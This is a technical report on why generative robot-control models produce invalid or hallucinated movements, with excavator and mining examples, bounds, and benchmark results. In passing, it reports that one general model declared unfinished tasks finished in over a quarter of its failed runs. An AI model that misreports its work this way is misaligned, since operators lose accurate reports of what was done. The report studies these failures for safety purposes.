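Suppose an excavator has to move its bucket past a concrete manhole that sticks up from the ground, and an overhead power cable prevents it from going over the top. The arm can swing a little to the left or right, and the training data contain both movements because operators prefer different sides. A single number can describe each movement by giving the bucket's distance in metres from the manhole's centre as it passes, positive to the right and negative to the left. At any value between −1 and +1, the bucket hits the concrete.

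Suppose that the noise is a single number too, and that −2 sends the bucket safely left and +2 safely right. The generator is continuous, so the movement never jumps when the noise changes gradually. As the noise goes from −2 to +2, the path must move across the manhole, and some values in between produce a collision. Soh and Lim call these values the seam. They prove that the seam has a probability above zero whenever a continuous generator covers two safe options that only forbidden movements connect, so more training data doesn't remove it.

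Without the cable in this example, paths over the top would connect the paths on the left with those on the right, and the theorem would no longer imply that there must be collisions.

The size of the seam depends on two quantities. $W$ is half the width of the gap between options, here 1 metre. $L$ is a limit on how fast the movement can change with the noise, so a small $L$ means a smooth model. Soh and Lim assume that the options lie at least $2W$ apart and that a forbidden band of width $W$ surrounds each one. For $M$ options, they derive the lower bound

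$$H \ge \sum_{i=1}^{M}\left[\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_i)+\frac{W}{L}\right)-p_i\right]-q$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The limit $L$ may hold only for noise within a certain distance of zero. $p_i$ is the probability that the noise falls within that distance and leads to option $i$, and $q$ is the probability that it falls outside. If the limit holds everywhere, $q$ is zero.

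With two equally likely options, each has probability $p$, and the invalid movements make up the rest, so $H = 1 - 2p$. Putting this into the bound gives

$$1-2p \ge 2\,\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)+\frac{W}{L}\right)-2p$$

which simplifies to $p \le \Phi(-W/L)$. For a ratio $W/L$ of 0.1, each option can have a probability of at most 46.0%. At least $2\Phi(0.1)-1$, or about 8%, of the generated movements are then invalid. For the excavator, this ratio means that the path shifts by at most 10 metres for each unit of noise. Crossing the 2-metre gap takes at least 0.2 units, for example from −0.1 to +0.1, and Gaussian noise falls in that range about 8% of the time.

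The 8% comes from an assumed ratio, not a measurement of any robot. At a ratio of 0.01 the minimum falls to 0.8%, and at 0.001 to 0.08%, or one movement in 1,250. A model whose output changes more sharply with the noise can therefore make impossible movements rare, but it can't eliminate them. Developers still have reason to prefer smooth models, because smoothness is associated with stable training and steady behaviour.

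Favouring one side also lowers the minimum collision rate. If the excavator goes left 99% of the time and the ratio is still 0.1, the minimum is about 0.4%. If it never goes right, the minimum falls to zero, but the machine loses an option it may need when a truck blocks the left side.

Soh and Lim tested the bound on a toy problem with no robot. Valid actions were points in horizontal strips on a plane, with forbidden gaps between the strips. They trained small flow-matching and diffusion models on valid points only, then drew a million samples from each. Both kinds of model produced points in the gaps. The share of invalid points rose roughly in line with the number of strips and also grew with the estimated ratio $W/L$. The experiment shows that a model can produce invalid actions after seeing none in training, but its rates can't be used to estimate how often a model controlling an excavator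 would do so.

Each of a robot's commands is so small that, over 20 milliseconds, it can safely move left, right or straight ahead. Soh and Lim accept this, but point out that the gap reappears over a whole chunk or task. For example, repeated small movements straight ahead would take the robot to the manhole.

### Movements with little room for error

Some tasks have a single solution and hardly any tolerance. An arm sliding a bolt into a hole in a steel beam can hold the bolt at various distances from the beam, but it must line the bolt up with the hole both sideways and vertically. The valid positions form a region that is long in one dimension and thin in the other two. Cutting the tolerance from 2 mm to 1 mm halves both thin dimensions, which leaves a quarter of the volume. The model must then assign four times the probability density to that region to succeed as often as before.

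In general, if an action has $d$ dimensions and valid actions can vary freely in $k$ of them, the probability of success at a small tolerance $\delta$ satisfies

$$S(\delta) \le C\,\delta^{\,d-k}\,p_{\max}$$

where $C$ depends on the shape of the region and $p_{\max}$ is the highest probability density within it.

The noise starts out widely spread, so the model has to create that density. It can collapse, which means squeezing a large region of noise into a tiny region of movements. Or it can fold, which means sending many separate noise values to the same movement. If it does too little of both, it hallucinates. For a failure rate of at most $\eta$, Soh and Lim show that

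$$N\,\sigma^{-d} \ge \frac{1-\eta}{C\,\rho}\,\delta^{-(d-k)}$$

Here $N$ is the largest number of noise values that lead to the same action, $\sigma$ is the smallest factor by which the mapping from noise to action scales local distances (0.1 means distances shrink to a tenth), and $\rho$ is the highest density of the noise. As the tolerance shrinks, the right-hand side grows without limit, so $N$ must grow or $\sigma$ must shrink.

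In theory, flow-matching models cannot fold because each of their steps is reversible, so they have to collapse. Many mild squeezes multiply to the same effect as a single violent one, which would be badly behaved. Soh and Lim offer this as a reason why step-by-step refinement helps with contact tasks. The minimum number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the required precision. For example, if an action has seven dimensions, five of them thin, and each step shrinks distances by at most 20%, halving the tolerance adds about two steps to that minimum.

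The toy experiment for this result, which also involved no moving robot, used the same seven dimensions, five of them constrained. The models generated positions for a gripper around a mug, where only the height and the angle around the mug could vary freely. Halving the tolerance in this setup requires 32 times the density. The share of invalid grasps rose sharply as the tolerance tightened, and models with more refinement steps squeezed less in each step.

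Digging loose soil requires much less precision, because a bucket that enters a few centimetres off target still fills. The precision result is more relevant to setting bolts, drilling for anchors or loading explosives into blast holes in a mine.

### Long tasks

Even rare errors add up over a long task. Soh and Lim show that the probability of completing a task of $T$ steps is at most

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\gamma_t$$

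where $\gamma_t$ is the model's best chance of choosing a useful action when $t$ steps remain. With a 99% chance at every step, a task of 100 steps succeeds at most 37% of the time. At 99.9% the figure is 90%.

An action is useful if it is valid and the robot can still reach the goal in the remaining steps. A small error that the robot has time to correct counts as useful, so the 1% covers only actions that are invalid or errors that come too late to correct. A robot with generous time limits may make many small errors and still have a $\gamma_t$ very close to 1.

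Grouping actions into chunks raises the success rate only if a chunk is more reliable than its steps would be separately. With ten chunks of ten steps, the robot makes ten decisions instead of a hundred, and if each chunk succeeded 99% of the time, the whole task would succeed 90% of the time. But if each step has an independent 99% chance of success, a ten-step chunk succeeds only 90% of the time and the whole task 37% of the time, the same as without chunks. Longer chunks are also harder to get right because the robot commits to them before it has new images, so Soh and Lim expect an intermediate length to work best. Checking candidate plans before acting can help too, but the checker's own errors limit how much.

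### Do trained models behave this way?

The bound for separate options applies only to a model that covers them, and many trained models apparently don't. Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (*Much Ado About Noising*, 2025) compared noise-based models with plain regression, which gives one fixed answer for each observation, on 28 common benchmarks, including fine-tuning π0. They also looked for separate options in situations that should have produced them. In Push-T, a robot pushes a T-shaped block. When the robot is on the block's line of symmetry, it can go round either side equally well, but every movement the model generated from there went to the same side.

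They also replaced the model's usual output with the average of 64 outputs. If the outputs had been split between left and right, the average would have gone down the middle and success would have collapsed. It barely changed:

| Task | Random noise | Zero noise | Average of 64 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 97% | 97% | 95% |
| Kitchen | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| Tool-Hang | 80% | 78% | 76% |

Pan and colleagues suggest that because observations are so detailed, two demonstrations rarely show different actions for nearly the same view. The model then learns to switch sides when the view changes slightly. But a continuous model that goes left for one view and right for a slightly different one should still go down the middle for some view in between. Collisions would then depend on where the bucket starts rather than on the noise.

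Zero noise did almost as well as random noise and removes randomness from the output, but it is a poor fix where two options really exist. In the symmetrical excavator example, zero lies in the middle of the seam between the two options and sends the bucket straight into the manhole.

Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) independently reached a similar mathematical conclusion in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*. A smooth generator cannot give substantial probability to many well-separated options unless it has either sharp transitions in the noise or "bridge" regions of invalid actions. Their tests on simulated navigation and on a physical robot with a two-option task supported this. But they found few real choices between options in the standard simulation benchmarks, where plain regression remained competitive. The mathematics therefore looks sound, but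 the usual benchmarks seldom test the situation it describes. Excavator data from many operators with different habits might contain more such choices, though nobody in these studies measured that.

The evidence on precision is more favourable to Soh and Lim. Pan and colleagues found that noise-based models clearly beat regression only on a few tasks that demand high precision. On Tool-Hang, which requires a precise insertion, the noise-based model succeeded 78% of the time and regression 58%. The advantage came from refining the answer in steps and adding noise during training. Soh and Lim cite this result to support their account. However, a simpler model with two steps and no noise at run time performed about as well as the nine-step version, so the benchmarks don't show that precise work needs many steps.

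### Choosing a side first

A robot can avoid the seam by making a discrete choice, left or right, before it generates the continuous movement. BeT, an earlier method described in *Conditional Trajectory Peaks* (2026), does this by grouping actions into categories, predicting a category and then predicting a continuous adjustment within it. Soh and Lim recommend such hybrids, and they also list token-based models among the designs that can jump between options without passing through the middle. The discrete choice can still be wrong. If the planner picks the left side and a truck is parked there, even a flawless generator will direct the robot toward the truck.

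The generator also has to follow the chosen option. Ma, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MOSS*, found that the noise values behind different options occupy distinct regions, but that the boundaries between these regions blur in practice, partly because data is limited and demonstrations are uneven. Their method gives each option its own distribution of starting noise. These distributions move apart near a decision point and merge when only one option is sensible. *MARS Policy* (2026) also relies on the observation that several options matter only at certain moments, and it adds noise mainly then.

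On three tasks with real robot arms, the MOSS robot took the requested option in 84.2% of runs on average and completed the task in 85.3%. A comparison model that received the choice as an ordinary input took the requested option in only 40.9% and completed the task in 73.3%. Evidently, giving a generator an instruction such as "go left" as an input doesn't ensure that it will follow it. Even with MOSS, about one run in six didn't follow the request, which would be far too many if a person were standing on the other side.

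### Correcting course from new images

A robot that receives fresh images can often detect that the bucket is drifting towards the manhole and steer away. Once the bucket is well to the left, the new view makes left the obvious choice. Black and colleagues report that π0.5 is generally good at retrying after a failed attempt, but retrying can't undo damage such as a broken gas pipe.

Replanning can also introduce errors. The model normally generates each new chunk of actions from fresh noise. *SEAM* (2026) explains that consecutive chunks can therefore be incompatible, even when the views are similar. For example, one chunk might move the bucket left and the next move it right. *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) proposes starting from the robot's recent actions instead of Gaussian noise, which might make such reversals rarer.

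Blending the two chunks does not solve the problem. Black and colleagues tested it on a real two-armed robot running π0.5, with tasks such as folding shirts and plugging in a network cable. They added delays of 100 or 200 milliseconds to simulate a larger model or a distant data centre. Both versions of blending made the arms oscillate so violently that they triggered the robot's protective stop. The researchers' method, which keeps the commands already under way and fits the rest of the new chunk to them, lost no performance at either delay.

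This is physical evidence that a mixture of two valid movements can be unusable. It isn't direct evidence of Soh and Lim's seam, because the movements were mixed outside the generator. Longer delays made blending fail, so the result matters for any site where a machine depends on a network.

### How often VLAs come too close

Wei and colleagues measured invalid movement in a VLA more directly, in simulation. They used RDT-1B, a diffusion-based model with 1.2 billion parameters, to control a single arm that had to reach a coloured cube without touching another cube nearby. They trained the model on 40 demonstrations, then moved the obstacle and ran the task again. The arm hit the obstacle or came within 2 cm of it in 29.5% of runs when they moved it by up to 10 cm, and in 46% when they moved it to a substantially different place that was still in the way.

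They then trained the same model with an extra penalty for any predicted position less than 10 cm from the obstacle. The rates fell to 7.5% and 30.25%. The arm also reached its target more often, so it wasn't just keeping its distance from everything. Calculating the penalty required the obstacle's exact position during training, but at run time the model had only camera images and the instruction.

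More demonstrations narrowed the difference. These are the results for the larger shifts, where a safe success means staying more than 2 cm from the obstacle and finishing within 10 cm of the target:

| Demonstrations | Hit or within 2 cm: imitation only | With penalty | Safe success: imitation only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 46.0% | 30.25% | 8.25% | 29.0% |
| 80 | 29.5% | 21.0% | 13.5% | 23.25% |
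| 120 | 31.0% | 27.0% | 19.0% | 23.0% |

The generator's design was the same throughout, so many of the close passes must have come from what the model had learned and not from an unavoidable seam. However, the imitation-only model got no safer between 80 and 120 demonstrations. With 40 demonstrations, a stronger penalty cut close passes to 14.75% and kept safe success at 30%, but combining it with a wider 15 cm margin reduced safe success to 18.25%. The experiment doesn't separate the possible causes of the remaining failures. It also used few demonstrations and only cubes as obstacles, and an excavator would need a margin much larger than 2 cm around a person.

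For robots that drive or walk, the usual scoring can hide collisions. *Successful but Unsafe* (Pham, 2026) points out that many simulated navigation tests let a robot slide along an obstacle after hitting it and still count the run as a success. Pham tested five navigation agents, including VLAs, with sliding turned off, so that a collision blocked the robot's movement. A simple guard that rejected risky forward moves and steered the robot clear reduced the steps with collisions by 62% to 98%, and more runs reached their destination. Pham also found that a safe alternative close to the agent's preferred action was rarely available. If the same is true of a delivery robot on a building site, a small correction to a bad movement will often not be enough, and the robot will have to stop or take a different route.

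Excavator research has not yet produced comparable figures. *From Target Selection to Digging* (2026) reports that one learned controller, ExACT, was trained on demonstrations from a real excavator but evaluated with recorded observations and a motion simulator. Another, ExT, completed a full excavation workflow on a real machine. In the paper's own system, one component uses laser measurements to select where to dig, a second moves the arm there, and a model trained on demonstrations handles only the digging and lifting. It was tested over five scoops in a row. This division is close to the hybrid that Soh and Lim recommend, because it chooses the target before the movement. However, five successful scoops, or even one complete workflow, are too few trials to reveal a fault that appears once in a thousand swings.

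It is also uncertain whether the theory applies to the excavators already at work, because Bedrock's description of its model doesn't establish that the model starts from noise or ever has to choose between two sides of an obstacle.

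## Why do rare situations make these errors more likely?

Models make more mistakes in situations that their training data represent poorly. A robot on a working site can encounter problems in four ways, only two of which are closely related to training data.

| Source of the trouble | Construction example | Mining example |
|---|---|---|
| An event that is rare in the training data | A gust topples a stack of insulation boards into the robot's path | Part of a tunnel roof falls behind a loader |
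| A familiar object in a new arrangement | A ladder lies flat across a doorway | A haul truck stands sideways across a ramp |
| A change since the last survey | The crew took down the hoist on Friday | Last night's blast left rock where the map shows clear floor |
| A hazard that the sensors cannot see | A live cable runs inside the wall that the robot is about to drill | An old tunnel lies just beneath the pit floor |

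More varied training data could help with the toppled boards and the ladder, but not with the hoist, because general knowledge about hoists doesn't reveal that this one is gone. That robot needs newer records or a look at the building's east face. Photographs can't reveal a cable behind plaster, so the drilling robot needs a cable detector, an accurate drawing or a rule against drilling where nobody has checked. Naderi and colleagues rated construction sites and mines high on change and low on observability, so outdated maps and hidden hazards are common there, even if each particular one is rare.

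### How little of the training data comes from sites

The vision-language model CLIP learned from 400 million image–text pairs, as Khan, Waheed and Moon note in *Foundation Model Driven Robotics* (2025). Recordings of robot movements are much scarcer because a person usually has to steer the robot through each one. Open X-Embodiment, which pools recordings from many laboratories, holds just over a million, according to the Toyota Research Institute's *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025).

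Data from construction and mining sites is even harder to find. Bui and Chodosh (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Understand Construction Workers?*, describe labelled construction data as scarce, and their test set has 1,000 photographs. Addy, Gurumadaiah and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Dataset for Underground Miner Detection in Diverse Scenario*, recorded thermal images of miners at work underground because there was no comprehensive dataset for training detection software. *Explaining the Unseen* (2025) uses images of mine disasters from the web and scenes from disaster films. That was a sensible way to get any pictures at all, but an explosion in a film may look quite different from a real one seen through a dusty lens.

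Three-dimensional data are particularly scarce. Khan and colleagues list the lack of data that combine several kinds of sensing among the main bottlenecks in robotics, and note that language models have no inherent ability to handle metric quantities. A captioned photograph of a doorway seldom records its width, which determines whether a loaded robot can fit through. Companies' private recordings, such as Bedrock's tens of thousands of hours of fieldwork, probably ease the shortage for everyday digging, but roof falls and toppled stacks will be rare in those recordings too.

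### Why a model can stay confident

A language model's softmax function always divides 100% of the probability among the possible next words, leaving none for situations unlike anything in the training data. "I don't know" can be the most probable answer only if training raised its score in similar situations, and training is least likely to have done that for rare ones. A ladder across a doorway looks much like the ladders in ordinary photographs, so the model may give "the way is clear" as high a probability as usual. Many VLAs give no confidence figure and turn any image they receive into a movement.

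Even a model whose confidence is usually accurate can be badly wrong in rare situations. Engineers call a model calibrated if, for example, it is right about 90% of the time when it gives its answers a 90% probability. Suppose a planner gives each of 10,000 decisions a 90% probability of being right, but is right in only 20% of the 100 decisions that involve unfamiliar situations. If it is right in 90.7% of the other 9,900, its overall accuracy is still about 90%, so a calibration check would not reveal the problem. Methods that calibrate when a robot should ask for help have the same problem if their test cases include few unfamiliar situations.

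### Facts seen once and tests that reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a statistical reason why a lack of experience leads to wrong answers instead of no answer. It starts from the general result that a model's error rate when generating statements is at least roughly twice its error rate when judging whether statements are valid. A model that can't tell true statements from false ones will therefore produce false ones.

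Their clearest case is a fact with no pattern behind it, such as a birthday. A model that never read someone's birthday can't work it out. They estimate how often this happens using Alan Turing's idea that the share of samples seen exactly once approximates the chance that the next sample will be new. If 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, about a fifth of further questions would concern birthdays the model has never seen. A model that imitates its training text will supply dates anyway, and nearly all of them will be wrong.

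The formal bound, which holds with at least 99% probability, is

$$r \ge s - \left(\frac{2}{m} + \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}} + \delta\right)$$

$r$ is the model's error rate, and $s$ is the share of the $N$ training samples that state a fact found nowhere else in the data. $m$ is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any of the questions, which is 364 for birthdays. $\delta$ measures how badly calibrated the model is. With 100 million samples, a 20% share of one-off facts and perfect calibration, the correction terms subtract about 2 percentage points from that share, so the model errs at least 18% of the time. Kalai and Vempala proved a related bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), for a setting without questions or the option of answering "I don't know".

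The bound applies to base models, which have only learned to imitate text. Developers then train them further and could teach them to answer "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for that answer. If a model has 30% confidence in an answer, guessing has an expected score of 0.3 points and abstaining scores zero, so guessing is always the better strategy. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold $t$, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a mistake. At a threshold of 90%, a mistake loses 9 points, and the same guess has an expected score of −6.

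Robot tests usually have the same flaw. In one part of the *RoboColosseum* study (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), evaluators stopped any run that risked damage and gave it zero, the same score as a robot that never moved. A developer who picks the model with the best success rate therefore has no reason to prefer one that stops when it should. The pressure to keep acting is less direct than for language models, though, because most VLAs learn by copying demonstrations rather than by maximizing a score.

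### What does not carry over from birthdays to robots

The 20% in the birthday example is not an estimate of how often a robot will err in a new situation, because the physical world has patterns that a model can learn and birthdays don't. A model that has never seen a ladder across a doorway may have seen planks, pipes and hoses on floors, and the rule "don't drive over long things" covers the ladder too. A robot can also usually pass a pallet safely along many different paths, whereas a question about a birthday has only one right answer out of 365.

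Some facts about a site are arbitrary, such as a machine's load limit, which circuit is live this morning, or the date the crew removed a hoist. But these facts generally don't appear in the training data at all, so no model could have learned them, and it has to get them from the site's records.

The theory also assumes that the questions a model receives resemble its training data. The case that matters most on a site is when they don't. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors in that case and name such shifts as a separate cause of mistakes, but their bound doesn't quantify the increase.

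Robots differ from question-answering models in two further ways. A robot can look again, drive closer or touch an object, so it may discover its mistake before doing damage. However, once it has begun to act, it has no harmless equivalent of "I don't know". An excavator that stops because it is unsure may leave a two-tonne pipe hanging over a trench with a pipelayer in it. Only a weaker claim carries over from question-answering to robots. Training by imitation does not make a model hold back where it lacks experience, and tests that count only successes won't correct this.

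### What happens when researchers change the scene

Many VLAs score above 90% on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks such as putting a tin of soup in a basket. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, changed one thing at a time and ran ten models again. Four of them show the range, with success rates in per cent:

| Model | Unchanged | Camera moved | New starting pose | Objects moved or added | New lighting | Instruction reworded |
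|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 77.1 | 85.8 | 81.5 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 70.4 | 79.6 | 61.0 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 34.3 | 59.1 | 71.8 |
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 31.6 | 4.4 | 26.8 |

Fei and colleagues' description of the camera changes as modest is only partly fair. Some turned the camera by as little as 2 degrees, but others moved it to as much as twice its original distance or swung it far round the scene. An excavator's camera is bolted on and seldom shifts that much relative to the machine. A small shift from a knocked bracket is more realistic, but the averages don't separate small shifts from large ones.

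The object tests are more worrying for site work. Several models performed almost as well when the researchers added clutter, but much worse when the target was in a new position. Fei and colleagues conclude that the models had learned where the target usually stood more than what it was.

The good results for reworded instructions are misleading too. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on one group of tasks with no instruction. When the researchers asked for the tomato sauce instead of the soup, success fell almost to zero, and the robots tended to carry out the original task. If a supervisor told such a robot to stay away from its usual pallet because someone was kneeling behind it, the robot might drive there anyway.

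Newer models also fail more often when conditions change. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tested 17 models, including π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, on eight LIBERO tasks with 42 kinds of change. Success ranged from 64% to 98% in the original scenes. It fell to between 34% and 71% when the change came before the robot started, and to between 35% and 82% when it came while the robot was working. Some models went through the grasping motion after the researchers had removed the object. HEAL's language-model planners made a similar mistake in planning when they put a missing washing machine back into their goals. Both are hallucinated actions, although *LIBERO-Pro2.0* cautions that reaching for a missing object doesn't by itself prove that the models had memorised their training scenes.

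The timing of a change affects whether a robot succeeds, and the effect is hard to predict. One model, LingBot-VA, succeeded 57% of the time when the place for putting things down had moved before the start, but only 29% when it moved partway through. Camera changes had the opposite effect, with 6% success when they came before the start and 61% when they came during the task. A crew that tests a robot with the pallet in various places therefore hasn't tested what happens when a forklift moves the pallet while the robot is approaching.

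More varied training helps robots handle some changes much better than others. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on over 20,000 successful runs from altered scenes. Its success rate with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but with a new starting pose it rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. The test used the same kinds of change as the training, so the gain shows that a model can learn variations that someone anticipated. Models with different designs struggle with different changes. The success rate of the model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) did not drop when instructions were paraphrased and dropped by less than 2 points under new lighting, but it fell to 9.8% when the camera moved.

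None of these figures is a count of hallucinated or infeasible actions, since a robot can also fail a task harmlessly by hesitating until time runs out. The tabletop scenes also had no mud, dust or people. The results make it likely that a model tested in one part of a site will do worse in another, but they don't show how much worse.

### Does broad pretraining help?

Supporters of foundation models reasonably reply that fewer situations will be new to a model trained on broader data. The fair test is to compare it with a narrow model trained only for the job, and several experiments have done this.

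The Toyota study is the most careful. Its researchers pretrained a model on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, trained it further on individual tasks, and compared it with models that had each learned only one task. Evaluators of the physical robots didn't know which model they were watching. In simulation, the pretrained model was clearly better on 3 of 16 tasks in familiar conditions and on 10 of 16 when the researchers changed the conditions. Its advantage was less marked on physical robots, where it was clearly better on 2 of 3 tasks in normal conditions and 2 of 5 in changed ones. Without the further training, the pretrained model did about as well as the single-task models in simulation and sometimes worse on physical robots.

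Morgan, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum V2*, found a trade-off. They trained π0.5, which has broad pretraining, and ACT, a much smaller model without it, on 100 demonstrations of each of 28 simulated tasks. Changes in colour, texture, light and camera position reduced success by about 29% on average for ACT and by 8% to 10% for π0.5. In unchanged scenes, however, ACT was the better model:

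| Test | ACT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Success in unchanged scenes, one arm | 29.2% | 21.2% |
| Success in unchanged scenes, two arms | 44.5% | 12.6% |
| Average fall after visual changes, one arm | 28.6% | 7.7% |
| Average fall after visual changes, two arms | 29.1% | 9.9% |
| Average fall with random object positions, one arm | 21.8% | 12.9% |
| Average fall with random object positions, two arms | 40.9% | 51.4% |

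π0.5 performed worse to begin with, so the falls in its performance make it look somewhat more robust than it is. Its pretraining also seems to help more with changes in the appearance of objects than with changes in their position. Morgan and colleagues suggest that web images improve a model's vision, while its movements still depend on a much smaller amount of robot data. On a site, such a model would recognise a ladder in poor light more reliably than it would find a new way round it.

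The strongest result for breadth comes from a different design, tested by Fang, Guo and colleagues (2026) in *World In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot Manipulation*. General models, including GPT-6.1-Sol, controlled two simulated arms through software tools for finding, grasping and placing objects. For each of 50 tasks, the model got one demonstration, practised in simulation and wrote itself notes. When textures, lighting, clutter and table heights were randomised, three of the general models kept 95% to 101% of their original success rates. Models that had learned movements directly from 50 demonstrations of each task kept at most 65%, even though many of them also had broad pretraining.

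This suggests that where a system stores its knowledge matters. A note to grasp a mug by the handle still applies on a different table, where a learned arm movement may fail. The tools also contributed, because they locate objects with depth measurements, which new wallpaper doesn't affect. The general models still made the kind of errors this report covers. In more than a quarter of its failed runs, GPT-6.1-Sol accepted an unfinished task as finished. On a physical robot, with the whole plan fixed in advance, the system succeeded in 30 of 40 runs across four simple tasks.

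Evidence from construction is more limited. In *Generalizable Skill Learning for Construction Robots with Crowdsourced Natural Language Instructions* (2025), GPT-4o predicted the next action in unseen construction tasks with 100% accuracy, while a narrower statistical model got none right. The test used only language, so it shows that GPT-4o can predict the usual order of work, but not that a robot could do the work in an unusual room. *Sample-Efficient Robot Skill Learning for Construction Tasks* (2025) came closer to testing physical work. A VLA with little task-specific training picked up a panel in 60% of attempts in one scene and 100% in another, and a reinforcement learning system (one that learns from rewards) performed similarly after extra tuning.

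*RoboColosseum* is the best check on all this because it tested real robots in varied places. Nguyen and colleagues ran 5,699 paired comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, offices, food courts and factories, and local evaluators chose the tasks. They tested five VLAs and three general models, none of them trained for the particular task. No system succeeded more than 13% of the time in any category of task. Across all systems, the success rate was 30.7% on the tasks that evaluators rated easiest and 0.4% on the hardest.

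In another part of the study, the VLAs trained on 100 demonstrations of each task, recorded where they would be tested. π0.5 then succeeded in 84% of runs on one type of robot arm and 94% on a two-armed robot. The tasks differed, so the two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable, but training at the test location evidently helps a great deal. Results can still vary widely between tasks. After the same training, LingBot-VLA v2 opened a drawer in all 25 attempts but never put a marker in a holder. On a walking humanoid, no model completed any task.

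Broad pretraining therefore probably reduces the effect of novelty, especially for appearance and the order of steps. The evidence doesn't support relying on it in place of demonstrations from the specific machine and site. The evidence also covers only the first two rows of the table of site hazards, and broad pretraining doesn't let a robot see what is behind plaster.

### Why tests miss rare failures

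LingBot's 25 successes with the drawer don't rule out a substantial failure rate. If the true rate were 11%, a run of 25 successes would still happen about one time in twenty. The Toyota researchers used 50 runs per task on physical robots and 200 in simulation, which is a lot for the field. Even with no failures, 50 runs would rule out only failure rates above about 5.8% at 95% confidence, and 200 runs would rule out only those above about 1.5%.

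The same arithmetic applies to hours of operation. If failures arrive at a constant rate $\lambda$ per hour, the probability of seeing none in $T$ hours is

$$P(\text{no failures}) = e^{-\lambda T}$$

For a machine with a constant failure rate of $\lambda$ per hour, setting the probability of no failures in $T$ hours to 5% gives $\lambda \approx 3/T$. If the machine runs for 3,000 hours (125 days of continuous work) without a failure, we can conclude only that its failure rate is probably below about one per 1,000 hours.

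Suppose a planner makes a serious error in one of every 10,000 decisions. An engineer who reviewed 1,000 decisions would have about a 90% chance of finding no serious errors, but a fleet that makes 20,000 decisions a day would produce two a day on average.

Assuming a constant failure rate is also optimistic, because failures cluster in unfamiliar situations. If a situation such as low sun on wet steel comes up once every 5,000 hours on average, and the robot fails every time, a 3,000-hour trial has a 55% chance of never including it. The chance is higher if the trial runs through a dry summer, so a clean record from that trial is weak evidence of how the robot will perform in November. Errors can also repeat. If a map still shows a hoist that is no longer there, it will mislead every robot that uses it until somebody corrects it.

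Testing each condition separately can underestimate how badly a robot will perform when several occur together. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes, running each combination 2,000 times, and found that OpenVLA-OFT did consistently worse than the separate results implied. On sites, changes such as dust, glare and a moved pallet coincide all the time. Twenty conditions make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, far more than anyone could stage with a real excavator.

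Simulation can supply many more trials, but its results need checking against real machines. Morgan and colleagues repeated five of their tasks on a physical arm, with ACT under seven conditions. Simulated success rates accounted for only about half of the variation in real ones ($R^2 = 0.49$). The simulator was better at predicting the relative effect of each change, with an average error of 12 percentage points. That is accurate enough to show which changes lower success rates the most, but much too coarse to detect a failure that occurs once in 10,000 decisions. The simulator also handles only rigid objects, so it leaves out loose soil, wet concrete and broken rock.

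## How often do these errors occur in construction and mining tests?

Error rates in construction and mining tests range from 0% to 100%, depending mainly on what the researchers asked the model to supply and what they counted as an error. *Zero-shot adaptable task planning for autonomous construction robots* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2026) describes the most detailed test of planning. The researchers fitted a four-legged robot with an arm and gave it only a job title, such as "Painter Tradesperson". Using a camera image of a staged work area and the robot's software documentation, the models had to infer what needed doing and write 50 to 100 lines of code for the robot.

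### A painter, a safety inspector and a floor tiler

The team compared four designs made from small open models, each with an assigned role, which the paper calls agents. In the one-agent design, a vision-language model (MiniCPM) took in the image and wrote the whole plan. The two-agent design left the coding to a language model (Llama 3 8B). The three-agent design used separate agents to describe the scene, plan and code, and the four-agent design added an editor to check the code against the scene description and the documentation. Each design did each of three jobs 20 times, for a total of 240 runs. GPT-4o did the same jobs in another 60 runs for comparison.

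The painter's scene had paint, primer, trays, rollers, a brush, a ladder and a sheet of plywood to paint. In the inspector's scene, a worker was handling wood without his hard hat and gloves, and the robot was supposed to pick up the hat and gloves and warn him. The tiler's scene looked like a half-finished job, with grout, spacers, trowels and other tools laid out.

Each plan was judged on three measures. Correctness meant that the plan used the right objects, recognised the purpose of the scene and called suitable robot functions. Temporal understanding meant that it put the steps in a sensible order and prioritised the objects that mattered. Executability meant that it did not invent spatial data, used only functions in the robot's documentation and named objects specifically enough to act on, for example by giving the brand of a paint can.

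GPT-4o scored all 300 plans in random order, with the design behind each one hidden, and two of the researchers checked the scores. The researchers chose GPT-4o so that no Llama or MiniCPM model would score plans from its own family, but GPT-4o also scored its own plans. Any bias toward those plans would have raised GPT-4o's results in the comparison.

The four-agent design averaged 6.5 out of 10 across the three measures in every job, and the three-agent design averaged 5.7. Executability was the weak point, with GPT-4o reaching only about 55% and the small-model designs about 80% of that, or roughly 44%. The paper's conclusion lists executability among the measures on which the four-agent design beat GPT-4o, but its results show the four-agent design and GPT-4o nearly level in two of the three jobs.

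The 55% is an average mark, so the share of plans that would have worked could be higher or lower. A plan can lose marks for the term "paint can" and still be harmless, or score well and still drive the arm into a wall because of one bad coordinate. The marks also apply to the written code, not to what the robot did when it ran it.

### What went wrong in the painting job

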